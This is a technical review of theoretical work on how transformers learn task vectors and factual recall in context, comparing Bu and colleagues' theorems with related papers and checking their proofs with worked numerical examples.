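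In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) studied broad and narrow concepts using unembedding vectors, which a model compares with its final activation to score each possible next token. They first *whitened* the vectors, using a linear change of coordinates to make the vocabulary vary equally in all directions. In these coordinates, the vector for "bird" should be the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular vector that narrows "animal" to "bird". They tested this on Gemma and LLaMA-3 with more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning.

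The labels in the data model have this structure, since Beijing is "capital" plus a perpendicular refinement. The panda example fits less well. A national flower is one kind of national symbol, so on Park and colleagues' account its vector should contain the vector for "national symbol", but the data model makes the two perpendicular. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) also points out that Park and colleagues' method covers only the unembedding layer and single-token concepts. But Bu and colleagues need the same geometry in the vectors that enter the attention layer.

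Critics doubt that the measurements reveal anything about concepts. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* reports that Park and colleagues' code also produced perpendicular directions for groups of random words, and for joy and sadness, which one would expect to be opposites. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* calls the results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces", and a longer version of that essay gets the same geometry from random, untrained vectors after whitening. The dot product of two random unit vectors in d dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√d, or about 0.02 for the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma 2B.

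This is a serious objection to treating the results as evidence about hierarchies, but it barely weakens the data model. The proof needs unrelated directions to be nearly perpendicular, regardless of why they are. Its stronger premise is that related words share components. The arithmetic depends on Beijing and Tokyo sharing a component a_k, and on China and Beijing sharing a component b_k, which random vectors would not provide.

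Within one task, the perpendicularity of a_k and b_k is almost a matter of definition. Take any two label vectors y₊ and y₋ of equal length, and let a be half their sum and b half their difference. Then

a · b = (‖y₊‖² − ‖y₋‖²)/4 = 0.

The assumption that does the work is that the query words contain the same b.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, offer a simple explanation of where such geometry comes from. They begin with word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector based on the words that occur near it. Words that are close in the WordNet hierarchy tend to occur together more often. If this tendency depends only on the number of steps between two words, then in the idealised case so does the dot product of their vectors. Call it f(n) for n steps. Bird and fish are each one step from animal, so

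animal · (bird − fish) = f(1) − f(1) = 0.

The direction that separates the two classes is therefore perpendicular to the vector of the broader class, just as b_k is perpendicular to a_k, although nothing in the training enforces this. Nava and Wyart prove that the main directions of variation separate the broad branches of a hierarchy first and then the finer ones. They find this pattern in word2vec and in the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B. They conclude that the geometry is real but that concept directions need not be exactly perpendicular.

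Their account also implies that related words should be slightly similar, because f is positive in general. For a small hierarchy of organisms, they fit f(n) = 1.967 · exp(−1.235 n), which gives bird and fish a cosine similarity of about 0.08. The data model of Bu and colleagues conflicts with this. Its two single-meaning query words for a task, 0.1 a_k + b_k and 0.1 a_k − b_k, have a cosine similarity of −0.98. Japan and China would be almost exact opposites, because the model leaves out whatever makes both of them countries.

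### The addition is already in the data

For words with a single meaning and no noise, the label minus the query word is

(a_k ± b_k) − (0.1 a_k ± b_k) = 0.9 a_k.

The relation "query plus task concept is approximately the answer" therefore holds before training starts. Gradient descent still has to train the network to use this relation by producing a vector close to a_k in the attention output. Showing that it does is a real result, because a network could also produce a vector that moves the sum away from the answer. But this result cannot explain why, in a language model, the vectors for "China" and "capital of" add up to something near "Beijing".

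The support for this premise is mainly empirical. Bu and colleagues plot activations from layer 22 of GPT2-medium for two tasks, one of which is naming a country's capital. In both, the query's activation plus the task vector lies near the answer's activation. The query has only a small component along the task vector, which is why the factor is 0.1. Some theoretical support comes from a result by Korchinski and colleagues, cited by Nava and Wyart, that relations like king − man + woman = queen must appear in word embeddings when discrete attributes, such as gender, control which words occur together.

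However, the plots show activations late in a deep network, whereas the data model places the same relation in the input embeddings. The earlier layers of GPT2-medium may be largely responsible for creating that relation. Bu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not study how task vectors arise in deeper layers. They also note that the vector Merullo and colleagues extracted for capitals does not exactly match the model's representation of the word "Capital".

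Whether the addition gives the right answer also depends on which other words the model could output. These come from its dictionary, which has seven vectors of length 1 per task (the two labels, the two query words, a_k, b_k and −b_k), plus the filler tokens. Every word in the dictionary has a single meaning, so China in the panda example, which has two, can be a query but not an answer. If the dictionary included China, it would score 1.492 in the symbol task, higher than Panda at 1.485, and the network would repeat the query.

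This happens because the residual stream adds the whole query to the output, including the parts unrelated to the task. With a third meaning, China would score 1.80, and Panda would stay at 1.485. A component shared by all countries could have the same effect. Bu and colleagues say in a footnote that they could allow dictionary entries with several meanings if they made additional assumptions. By this calculation, those assumptions would have to be substantial, such as a rule against answering with the query itself.

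### Questions that contain the task concept

In a question-answer sentence, the network must produce a_k ± b_k. The residual stream already supplies 0.1 a_k ± b_k, and the missing part is parallel to one token in the question. The network can therefore learn the task simply by finding that token and passing it on. The small component 0.1 a_k in the query word makes the token easier to find, because the attention scores can match the component to the token.

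Real questions usually name the relation, as in "What is the capital of Japan?" Bu and colleagues cite experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li in which a model needed question-answer data to learn to retrieve facts from biographies. Merullo and colleagues also used question-answer data to extract their task vectors. The data model is unrealistic in treating the relation token as identical to the vector that the network has to add. The English word "capital" has its own embedding, and a language model has to learn to turn it into whatever produces Beijing from China.

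At test time, a demonstration prompt contains no token equal to a_k, only labels in which a_k is mixed with low-level features and perhaps with other tasks. Retrieving a_k from those labels is harder than the problem the network was trained on, and the theorem covers this harder case.

### Fixed embeddings and one-token answers

The data model uses fixed embeddings and single-token answers. Bu and colleagues limit their conclusions to some factual tasks with one-token answers and do not claim that the mechanism explains factual recall in general. Many names need several tokens, and the model has no step for producing a second.

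Fixing the embeddings is easier to defend. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), who also fix them in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, argue that many parts of a large network use the same embeddings, so the embeddings cannot be tailored to one part's specific job. The drawback is that the theory takes the most useful structure as given. In real training, the embeddings and attention weights develop together, and Bu and colleagues suggest that they may reinforce each other.

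Work on embeddings fills part of this gap. Jiang and colleagues train both token and context vectors by gradient descent, and Nava and Wyart derive the geometry from word counts. *The Mutual Relationship between Corpus Frequency and Linear Representations in Language Models* examines how the frequency of facts in the training text relates to linear representations of factual relations. None of these theories includes an attention layer that learns to retrieve a task from demonstrations, so the embedding geometry and task retrieval are still explained separately.

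### Facts in the embeddings or in the weights

In the model of Bu and colleagues, Beijing goes with China because their embeddings have the same sign of b_k from the start. For "capital of", the weights only have to learn to handle the direction a_k, which works equally for countries with either sign of b_k, so the trained network stores no individual facts.

Nichani and colleagues start from the opposite assumption. Their embeddings are independent random unit vectors, so China and Beijing have nothing in common and the weights must store the connection. The basic device is an *associative memory*, a matrix that maps each input vector e_x to the vector u of its answer f(x):

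W = Σ_x u_{f(x)} e_xᵀ.

Multiplying W by e_x gives u_{f(x)} plus interference from all the other stored pairs. The correct answer scores about 1. For a wrong answer, each of the N stored pairs typically contributes about 1/d with a random sign, which adds up to about √N/d. The memory works as long as this sum stays well below 1, so it can hold on the order of d² pairs, up to logarithmic factors, provided that no two inputs share an answer. Perpendicular embeddings make the analysis of vector arithmetic tractable, but with one perpendicular vector per input, the memory could hold only d pairs. For d = 1,000, that is a thousand pairs instead of something approaching a million.

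Nichani and colleagues study a factual task with S subjects, such as countries, and R relations, such as "capital" and "president", which gives SR facts in total. A prompt contains one subject and one relation at random positions among noise tokens. Each relation has a separate set of at most D answers. They describe two ways one softmax attention layer can find the relevant tokens and produce the answer.

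If attention alone stores the facts, its value matrices map China to the sum of all answers about China, and "capital" to the sum of all capitals. Beijing gets the highest score because it is the only answer in both sums. If a feed-forward layer stores the facts, attention outputs the sum of the vectors for China and "capital", and the feed-forward layer maps this sum to Beijing. In both cases, the number of parameters needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts. No method can do much better, because a model with zero loss on random facts needs at least SR · log D bits. In experiments with many model shapes, the number of facts a trained network could recall with 99 per cent accuracy also grew linearly with its size.

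The version with a feed-forward layer also adds a task vector to a query vector, but the next layer then uses the sum to look up the answer. The sum itself is not close to the answer. This lookup is more like what Todd and colleagues inferred from language models, where the added vector seemed to trigger further nonlinear computation.

These constructions show that suitable weights exist. To study training, Nichani and colleagues analyse a simpler network with linear attention and perpendicular embeddings. They prove that gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size shrinks to zero, brings the loss to zero. If there are many more subjects than relations, the network learns the relations first. It then passes through a stage they call hallucination, where its prediction depends only on the relation, so a question about the capital of France produces the capital of a random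 country.

The likely reason for this order is that each relation appears in one of every R prompts, and each subject in only one of every S. In an experiment with 16 subjects, 4 relations and 8 answers per relation, the loss first levelled off at log 8, about 2.08, the loss from guessing among the answers of the correct relation. It fell to zero only later. The theorem would require at least 128 subjects for these values, so the effect seems to hold under weaker conditions than the proof requires. A softmax head with random embeddings went through the same stages.

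The two theories cover different parts of factual recall. Bu and colleagues prove that gradient descent trains softmax attention to retrieve a task concept, but in their model, the embeddings supply the facts. Nichani and colleagues let the weights store arbitrary facts, but their training theorem applies only to linear attention, and their prompts name the relation instead of giving examples of it.

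## Why training on demonstration prompts fails in this model

In the negative half of their main theorem, Bu and colleagues prove that a network trained on demonstration prompts fails to retrieve a clean task concept, even though its training data have the same format as the test prompts. The positive half covers training on question-answer sentences, with the same architecture, loss and test prompts.

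The theorem describes the cosine between each direction in the data model and the attention output before the network adds the query. After training on question-answer sentences, the cosine with a_k is Θ(1) and the cosine with every other direction shrinks to zero. After training on demonstration prompts, the cosines with a_k and b_k are both Θ(1). This output is a *hybrid vector*, which mixes the task concept a_k with the low-level feature b_k. Training on prompts made of question-answer sentences also produces hybrid vectors, so the question-answer format alone does not prevent them.

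A companion proposition shows that the 0-1 error of the answers from the network trained on question-answer sentences falls below any chosen ε if training lasts long enough, the test prompts contain enough demonstrations and the noise is low. For the other two kinds of training data, the error stays at Θ(1).

### What a hybrid vector does to the answer

Suppose the network should name capitals and retrieves 0.75 a_k + 0.66 b_k, which has length 1. As before, b_k has a plus sign for China and Beijing and a minus sign for Japan and Tokyo. The table gives each dictionary token's score for the task, with the scores for the clean vector a_k in the last column.

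| Token | China + hybrid vector | Japan + hybrid vector | Japan + a_k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beijing | 1.775 | 0.361 | 0.071 |
| Tokyo | −0.573 | 0.841 | 1.485 |
| China | 1.736 | −0.254 | −0.886 |
| Japan | −1.567 | 0.423 | 1.104 |
| "capital" (a_k) | 0.850 | 0.850 | 1.100 |
| b_k | 1.660 | −0.340 | −1.000 |
| −b_k | −1.660 | 0.340 | 1.000 |

The network still outputs Beijing for China. For Japan, the retrieved 0.66 b_k cancels two thirds of the −b_k in the query, leaving mostly a_k. The network therefore ranks "capital" slightly above Tokyo.

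Without noise, the network fails to answer Tokyo only if the cosine between the retrieved vector and b_k exceeds about 0.64. If Japan has a second meaning, the threshold drops to about 0.53, because the token for Japan in that other meaning then scores higher than Tokyo. A cosine of 0.3 would also count as Θ(1), yet the network would answer every noise-free query correctly. The constant error in the proposition therefore requires the constant in Θ(1) to be large, so it does not follow from the theorem's cosines alone.

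### How the low-level feature gets into the value matrix

The value matrix W_V multiplies z, the attention-weighted average of the tokens before the query. Each training example adds a small multiple of g zᵀ to W_V, where g is the direction in which the output should move to make the correct answer more likely. Training therefore makes W_V map the components of z to the components of g. Since the correct answer is a_k ± b_k, g contains b_k with the same sign as in the answer.

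In a question-answer sentence, z contains a_k and filler tokens but no b_k, because the query word is outside the attention sum. Training on these sentences therefore barely increases b_k · W_V b_k, which measures how strongly W_V passes on the low-level feature. In a demonstration prompt, every word and label contains either b_k or −b_k, so z contains s·b_k, where s is the average sign. A training example raises b_k · W_V b_k if s has the same sign as the answer, and lowers it otherwise.

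These changes would cancel in a perfectly balanced sample. Bu and colleagues argue that a random sample is never perfectly balanced, so the low-level features of demonstrations and queries co-occur unevenly. Their proof divides training into two phases. By Lemma 4.1, for at least one task per sign, |b_k · W_V b_k| grows in the first phase to at least the order the proof guarantees for a_k · W_V a_k. By Lemma 4.3, the two quantities remain of the same order in the second phase.

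A sentence following Lemma 4.3 describes the b_k components as negligible in networks trained on demonstrations, which contradicts both the lemma and the theorem. The sentence is probably a slip, since the appendix repeats the lemma's version.

### The simulations

Bu and colleagues ran simulations with 2 tasks, 100 filler tokens, 3,000 dimensions and 200 training examples. The network trained on question-answer sentences quickly reached zero test error in a run of 2,000 epochs (passes through the training data). The networks trained on demonstration prompts or on prompts made of question-answer sentences still had an error of about 0.2 after 5,000 epochs. Their value matrices had learned the low-level features in a disorganised way. Bu and colleagues report that demonstration training failed across various parameter settings.

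An error of 0.2 is far better than chance, since the dictionary has 114 tokens. Even a network that recognised the task but guessed between its two labels would have an error of 0.5. So the networks trained on demonstrations have learned to use both the demonstrations and the query, though not reliably.

### Would the failure survive a larger sample?

The proof needs the imbalance in the sample to stay above a fixed size. Sorting the N training examples by task and by the sign of the answer gives 2K classes, each with an expected size of N/(2K). By Lemma D.10, with high probability, every class is within 1 per cent of its expected size, and for each sign at least one class is off by at least 0.5 per cent.

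The second claim is false for large samples. Class size is a binomial random variable, so its typical relative deviation is about one over the square root of its expected value. The figures below assume many tasks.

| Expected class size | Typical deviation | Chance that a given class is off by at least 0.5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 1% | 62% |
| 100,000 | 0.32% | 11% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.00006% |

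With 100 tasks and a million examples per class, the chance that any of the 200 classes is off by 0.5 per cent is about 1 in 10,000. At 10,000 examples per class, the other half of the lemma fails, because about a third of the classes are off by more than 1 per cent. Both halves can hold only for a limited range of sample sizes, and the theorem's conditions set a minimum for N but no maximum.

The proof of the lemma mistakenly uses one constant to bound the probability that a class is nearly balanced, but with K fixed, this probability approaches 1 as N grows. (The proof also uses a threshold of 0.1 per cent, whereas the lemma says 0.5 per cent.) If growth along b_k is proportional to the imbalance, as the proof assumes, it shrinks like 1/√N relative to growth along a_k. For a fixed number of tasks and training steps, a large enough sample should then give a nearly clean task vector.

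The simulations do not test this because their classes are too unevenly sized. They use 200 examples in four classes of about 50, where the typical imbalance is 12 per cent, roughly 25 times the lemma's threshold.

The change in b_k · W_V b_k depends on the product of the answer's sign and the demonstrations' average sign s, not on class size. The data model draws these signs independently, so a surplus of plus-sign answers has no systematic effect, and only chance correlations between answers and demonstrations remain. If attention is even, with J demonstrations per prompt and n prompts for the task, growth along b_k starts at roughly 1/(0.55·√(Jn)) of the growth along a_k, where 0.55 is the share of a_k in an average token. The simulations have about 15 demonstrations per prompt and 100 prompts per task, which gives about 5 per cent.

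This is much too little to cause wrong answers, so something later in training must amplify it. Layer normalisation may be responsible. It fixes the length of the output, so the gradient can only change its direction. Once the output points almost along a_k, growth in that direction nearly stops, while growth along b_k continues. Over thousands of passes through the same 200 examples, a small chance correlation could then become a large component. This would be ordinary overfitting, and more data should reduce it.

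The proof also applies different standards to class imbalance in the two kinds of training. In question-answer training, z contains a_k and g contains ±b_k, so a surplus of one sign also trains W_V to turn a_k partly into b_k. Bu and colleagues treat this effect as negligible because the classes are balanced to within 1 per cent. For demonstration prompts, they treat an imbalance of 0.5 per cent as enough to make b_k grow at the same rate as a_k, up to a constant. By the first standard, this smaller imbalance should also be negligible.

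Even if the lemma held, it would guarantee only one affected task per sign, so perhaps only two of the K tasks, whereas the theorem claims a hybrid vector for every task. With only two affected tasks, the average error would be at most 2/K, so it would not stay constant as K grows. This gap looks repairable for sample sizes that leave a large fraction of the classes unbalanced.

The proposition also gives a constant error at every test prompt length above its minimum, but longer prompts should reduce the error. W_V can pass on b_k only if the demonstrations' average contains it. If attention is spread evenly over five positive and five negative demonstrations, s is zero, so the output contains almost no b_k, however large b_k · W_V b_k has become. In random prompts, s is typically about 1/√J, so it shrinks as prompts get longer.

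The simulations are thus better evidence of the failure than the proof, but they cover only small samples. It is an open question whether demonstration training still fails on a very large sample. The argument for question-answer training does not depend on the disputed half of the lemma.

### Learning from demonstrations without a task vector

Li and colleagues' network learns from demonstration prompts because it can copy the label of a matching demonstration. *Provably Transformers Harness Multi-Concept Word Semantics for Efficient In-Context Learning* (2024), an earlier paper by Bu, Huang and colleagues, also trains successfully on such prompts. Both models keep the labels in separate coordinates and have no residual stream, so nothing in the output interferes with the copied label.

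With a residual stream, copying can fail even when attention finds the right label. Suppose the query is Japan and an earlier demonstration contains the correct answer, Tokyo. If attention selects Tokyo and W_V passes it on unchanged, normalisation gives (a_k − b_k)/√2. Adding Japan gives

0.807 a_k − 1.707 b_k.

Tokyo scores 1.778 and Japan scores 1.779, so the network outputs the query, Japan. The residual stream already contains −b_k, and the copied label adds it again. This architecture therefore needs a retrieved vector that contains little of b_k, whereas a network without a residual stream needs the whole label.

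A network that fails to form a clean task vector may still learn in context. Training on demonstration prompts can teach it to solve new tasks if its architecture lets it copy labels. Some small transformers trained on demonstration prompts do form task vectors.

Bu and colleagues object that the earlier models are unrealistic because real language models process words and labels in the same way and have residual streams. They also argue that the earlier models need demonstrations with label patterns similar to the query's, so they do not infer the underlying function. For example, in the prompt "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris, China →", no demonstration contains Beijing. This is a fair objection to copying as an account of factual recall, but their own data model has only two labels per task, so with ten demonstrations the correct label is missing from fewer than 1 prompt in 1,000. Their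 model is therefore also a poor test of whether a network can give an answer that is missing from its prompt.

### Evidence from language models trained on questions

To justify training on question-answer data, Bu and colleagues cite two studies of language models. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*, used biographies of invented people. According to the summary in their follow-up, *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2* (2023), the dataset has 100,000 people with six attributes each, including birth city, university and employer. The models read everyone's biography but saw questions and answers about only half of the people, and were tested on questions about the other half.

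Some models trained on a mix of biographies and questions throughout. They answered more than 85 per cent of the test questions correctly, even when the data contained only one biography per person. Others trained on the biographies first and the questions afterwards. Their success depended heavily on augmentation, which means including several versions of each biography in the training data.

In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison with 10,000 invented people, each with a unique name and attributes such as birth date, job and blood type. According to Bu and colleagues' summary, mixed training increased both the number and the importance of the parameters that the model uses for both biographies and questions.

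These studies are only indirect evidence for the theorem. Both compare two schedules for presenting questions, and all the models train on questions at some point. Neither study, as described, compares training on question-answer data with training on demonstration prompts. Their test questions also name the attribute, as the training questions do, whereas the theorem is about transfer to prompts that never name the task. The language models also have to store the facts in their weights, which the network of Bu and colleagues does not have to do.

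The result that does carry over is that questions about some people can teach a model to retrieve facts about others. This fits the idea that question-answer data teach retrieval that does not depend on particular items. A direct test would use the same facts to train two copies of a language model, one on questions that name the relation and the other on word-label pairs. It would then compare how much information about individual items their task vectors contain.

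## Generalisation to new words and combined tasks

Three of the papers state theorems about test prompts that contain vectors absent from the training data. Li and colleagues replace the relevant patterns with new ones. Bu, Huang and colleagues (2024) build new words and labels from parts of old ones in *Provably Transformers Harness Multi-Concept Word Semantics for Efficient In-Context Learning*. The 2025 paper on vector arithmetic by Bu and colleagues also allows words with features unlike any in training.

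In the 2024 paper, words have the form a_k ± b_k, where a_k represents the concept and the sign of b_k determines the label. Labels have the form c_k ± d_k, in separate coordinates. Both papers by Bu and colleagues build new concepts by *conic combination*, a sum of vectors with non-negative coefficients.

| | Li and colleagues | Bu and colleagues, 2024 | Bu and colleagues, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
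| New patterns or concepts | Sums of old patterns, with coefficients that total at least 1 | Conic combinations of old concept parts | Conic combinations of old task concepts |
| New features that tell items apart | Not part of the model | Conic combinations of old ones | Any new directions |
| New prompts | Any with enough matching demonstrations | Any length, skewed concept frequencies | Any length, up to three shared tasks |
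| Proof | Written out | Written out | Omitted |

In all three theorems, the new vectors must be perpendicular to one another.

### Why recombined directions still work

Matrices act linearly, so once training has fixed what the key and query matrices do to the old patterns μ_1, …, μ_{M_1}, it has also fixed what they do to every linear combination of those patterns. In Li and colleagues' network, both matrices stretch all the relevant patterns by about the same factor and barely mix them, so they stretch a combination such as 0.6μ_1 + 0.8μ_2 by about that factor too.

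The experiments by Li and colleagues use three new patterns, here scaled to length 1:

μ′_1 = 0.3μ_1 − 0.3μ_2 + 0.64μ_5 + 0.64μ_6,
μ′_2 = (μ_1 + μ_2)/√2,
μ′_3 = (μ_3 + μ_4)/√2.

If each matrix doubles the relevant patterns, as in the earlier example with four demonstrations, a single demonstration that shares the query's new pattern again gets 0.948 of the attention. This step requires only that the patterns have the right length and be perpendicular to one another.

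The condition on the coefficients comes from the ReLU layer. Each large neuron responds about equally to every old pattern, so its response to a new one is proportional to the sum of the coefficients, S. In the proof, the output for a query with label +1 is at least proportional to β²S + 1, where β²S comes from the pattern and 1 from the label. If S is at least 1, the output is at least as large as in training, and the hinge loss stays near zero. (The written step multiplies a lower bound on each response by its coefficient, which is invalid for negative coefficients. It can be repaired if the responses are nearly equal, as they should be, since training treats all patterns alike.)

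A smaller sum weakens the output but doesn't necessarily change its sign. With β = 3, as in the experiments, S = 0.5 still gives 55 per cent of the training output, and the bound stays positive until S falls to −1/9. So the proof shows why a sum of 1 is enough, but it gives no reason to expect wrong answers when the sum is just below 1.

Li and colleagues tested a three-layer GPT-2 while varying the coefficients of μ_5 and μ_6 in μ′_1 and keeping its length fixed. The classification error was below 0.01 when S was at least 1 and rose when S was smaller. They take this as evidence that S must be at least 1. That may well be true for this model, but the model contains much that the proof does not describe, so the errors may have another cause. They also checked the mechanism in the one-layer network with coefficients of 0.64, and attention did concentrate on the demonstrations with the query's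 new pattern. The irrelevant parts of the test inputs could be ten times as large as in training.

### How new the recombined concepts are

Two conic combinations of perpendicular vectors are perpendicular only if they share no component. Their dot product is a sum of products of non-negative coefficients, so it is zero only if every product is zero. For example, (a_1 + a_2)/√2 is perpendicular to a_3 but not to (a_2 + a_3)/√2.

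The new task concepts in the 2025 paper are therefore only non-overlapping groups of old ones. With ten old tasks, one new concept could combine tasks 1 and 2, and another could combine tasks 3, 4 and 5. If there are as many new concepts as old ones, each group contains a single task, so the "new" concepts are the old ones.

Li and colleagues' theorem allows more, because coefficients can be negative. The following three patterns are perpendicular, have the right length, and each contain all three old patterns:

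(2μ_1 + 2μ_2 − μ_3)/3, (2μ_1 − μ_2 + 2μ_3)/3, (−μ_1 + 2μ_2 + 2μ_3)/3.

The coefficients of each new pattern sum to exactly 1. The squares of the sums S for a set of perpendicular patterns cannot total more than M_1, so a full set of M_1 new patterns can meet the condition S ≥ 1 only if every sum is exactly 1. Conic combinations of length 1 always have a sum of at least 1, so the condition restricts only patterns with negative coefficients.

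The proposition in the 2024 paper's main text does not require the new vectors to be perpendicular, but the lemma in the appendix does. The lemma also has as many new concepts as old. By the argument above, each new concept part must then be an old one, possibly rescaled, and the same holds for the features b_k and for the two parts of the labels. The pairing can change, so concept 1 may appear with the feature that belonged to concept 2, as in a_1 ± b_2.

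The trained network can handle new words because its attention relies on the features b_k, while its response to the concept parts stays near its initial size. Suppose the query is a_1 + b_2 and the prompt contains two demonstrations: a_1 + b_2 with label c_1 + d_1, and a_1 − b_2 with label c_1 − d_1. If b_2 contributes 2.25 to the first demonstration's attention score and −2.25 to the second's, the first gets 0.989 of the attention. The concept part a_1 adds the same amount to both scores, so it doesn't affect the attention weights. The label part of the output is c_1 + 0.978 d_1, which has the correct sign on d_1.

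Non-negative coefficients matter for the labels because the output neurons have learned to count both d_1 and d_2 towards +1. In a label containing d_1 − d_2, the two contributions would conflict.

Bu and colleagues tested this network, which they had trained on two concepts and four demonstrations per prompt, in three scenarios:

- prompts with two or five demonstrations
- one concept in 80 per cent of the test data and the other in 20 per cent
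- words with swapped features, a_1 ± b_2 and a_2 ± b_1.

They report that the network handled all three. The changes in length are small, and the guarantee for "any" length requires at least one demonstration to have the query's label. With random labels, a quarter of two-demonstration prompts would not meet this requirement.

The swap tests the most interesting part of the theorem but falls outside its conditions, which require the new b_k to be at least as long as the new a_k. In the training data, a_k is always longer than b_k, because the two words of a concept have a positive dot product, which equals ‖a_k‖² − ‖b_k‖². In the simulation, the lengths are 8.66 for a_k and 5 for b_k, and swapping features does not change them. The network's success suggests that the length condition is stricter than necessary, at least in this small case.

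Bu and colleagues call this kind of transfer "innovation" and connect it to creative answers from language models. In their example, a prompt pairs Isaac Newton with a fictional sentence about a machine that captures sunlight, and the model makes up an invention for Thomas Edison. The theorem is weak support for this reading because it covers only new pairings of parts the network has already learned.

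### New words for a known task

The larger gain in the 2025 paper is in the low-level features, which may be completely new. Suppose the only countries in training were China and Japan, and a test prompt asks for the capital of France. Let France be 0.1 a_C + b* and Paris a_C + b*, where a_C is the task concept "capital of" and b* is perpendicular to everything in the training data. Given the demonstrations "China → Beijing, Japan → Tokyo", a network that retrieves a_C cleanly computes

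h = a_C + (0.1 a_C + b*) = 1.1 a_C + b*.

Paris scores 1.485 and France scores 1.104, so the network outputs Paris, a word that appears in neither the training data nor the prompt. Li and colleagues' network could not do this because it needs a demonstration that matches the query. The new dictionary can also contain many more low-level features than tasks, which removes the limit of two answers per task at test time. As before, the embeddings supply the fact, since France and Paris share b* from the start.

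Bu and colleagues stress that the new features can also be differences of old ones, such as b_2 − b_3 (scaled to length 1), which their 2024 theorem excluded. They liken the result to a finding by Allen-Zhu and Li that data about frequently mentioned people help a model retrieve facts about rarely mentioned people.

The proposition as stated is too broad, however. It requires the new low-level features to be perpendicular to the new task concepts, but not to the old ones. Take

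a* = (a_1 + a_2)/√2 and b* = (a_1 − a_2)/√2.

These vectors meet the stated conditions, but the value matrix has learned to pass on both a_1 and a_2, so it passes on b* as strongly as a*. The key and query matrices also amplify b*, so attention shifts towards demonstrations with the query's sign. If attention concentrates on those demonstrations and is split evenly between their words and labels, the network retrieves 0.48 a* + 0.88 b*. The query word then scores 1.92 and the correct answer 1.74, so the network repeats the query word.

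Requiring new low-level features to be perpendicular to all the old task concepts fixes the problem. The France example and b_2 − b_3 both satisfy this condition, and in their discussion Bu and colleagues consider a b* perpendicular to the entire old dictionary. They omit the proof of the proposition "for brevity" and do not test the proposition in their simulations. Under the stronger condition, the result for new words follows naturally because the network passes on little besides task concepts.

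### Prompts that fit several tasks

The second half of the 2025 proposition covers prompts in which all the demonstrations share more than one task. The earlier prompt "Japan → Sakura, China →" is an example. According to Bu and colleagues, the network "would likely form" a weighted mixture of the shared task concepts,

w_1 a_1 + … + w_m a_m,

with positive weights that sum to 1. Layer normalisation then rescales the mixture to length 1.

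The proposition allows any prompt length and any distribution of meanings, subject to one condition. As printed, the condition requires the total number of meanings of the prompt's words to be much smaller than a tenth of the number of demonstrations. No prompt can satisfy this, because every word has at least one meaning. Presumably the condition should count only meanings outside the shared tasks. Even then, the test prompts must have far fewer such meanings than the training data, where a word has nearly one on average.

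The restriction to fewer than four shared tasks probably comes from a margin in the proof for ordinary prompts, which requires the retrieved vector to have a component above 0.5 along the task concept. An equal mixture of m concepts has a component of 1/√m along each, which is exactly 0.5 for m = 4. The network should handle more tasks than the proof allows. Without noise, an answer to one of the shared tasks scores higher than the query word if the component exceeds about 0.37, so up to seven equally weighted tasks would work.

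The proposition also doesn't specify which answer counts as correct. With equal weights, Panda and Peony have the same score, and noise determines which one is chosen. The error can be small only if both answers are acceptable, as Bu and colleagues treat them in the 2024 paper.

In the 2025 paper, they compare the mixture to *Bayesian model averaging*, a method that predicts by averaging the predictions of several hypotheses, each weighted by its probability given the data:

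p(answer | prompt) = Σ_k p(answer | task k, prompt) · p(task k | prompt).

Earlier work proposed this explanation of in-context learning in language models. On this interpretation, w_k is the network's estimate of the probability of task k, but no theorem in the paper shows that the weights equal these probabilities, and simple examples suggest they do not.

The network averages task vectors, whereas the Bayesian method averages predictions. Let a_S and a_F again be the symbol and flower concepts, with weights 0.7 and 0.3. Bayesian averaging gives Panda a probability of 0.7 and Peony 0.3. The network gives them scores of 1.428 and 1.056, which a softmax over these two answers alone converts to probabilities of 0.59 and 0.41. Even if the network retrieved pure a_S, Panda's probability would be only 0.67.

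The network also accumulates evidence differently from Bayesian inference. Suppose the prompt also includes the demonstration "France → Iris", where Iris is a national flower but not a national symbol. Every demonstration must contain the shared task, so Bayesian inference in this data model rules out the symbol task, apart from the effect of noise. If the network's attention is even, the two labels contribute two parts a_F and one part a_S, so the symbol task keeps a third of the weight. The network still ranks Peony first, at 1.410 against 1.094 for Panda.

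Uneven attention can move the mixture even further from Bayesian averaging. China has both meanings, so it matches Sakura on two concepts and Iris on only one. The trained matrices therefore give more weight to Sakura, whose label is ambiguous, than to Iris, the demonstration that identifies the task. The mixture still moves towards the better-supported task, and with even attention it often gives the same top answer as Bayesian averaging.

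### Families of related tasks

The unseen tasks in these theorems consist of a limited set of recombined directions. *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026) studies a continuous family, in which each task is a function and the prompt gives n of its values. The theory uses a finite set of *anchor functions*, chosen so that every task in the family is close to at least one. Each anchor gets a softmax weight based on how well it fits the demonstrations in the prompt, and the prediction is the weighted average of the anchors' values at the query. This is closer to Bayesian model averaging than the mixture of task vectors is, because it averages predictions.

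An experiment in the paper measures how much shared structure helps. The tasks are quadratic polynomials in five variables, which have 21 free coefficients. One transformer was trained on the whole family of polynomials, and another on a two-dimensional subfamily without being given its definition. Both were then tested on new tasks from the subfamily. As a baseline, ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients) fitted all 21 coefficients to each prompt separately. The table gives the mean squared errors.

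| Demonstrations | Trained on the whole family | Trained on the subfamily | Ridge regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.078 | 0.677 |
| 8 | 0.500 | 0.031 | 0.478 |
| 16 | 0.355 | 0.017 | 0.165 |
| 20 | 0.267 | 0.016 | 0.038 |

The transformer trained on the subfamily was more accurate with four demonstrations than ridge regression was with 16. It had learned the shared structure in training, so the prompt only had to show which task in the subfamily to perform.

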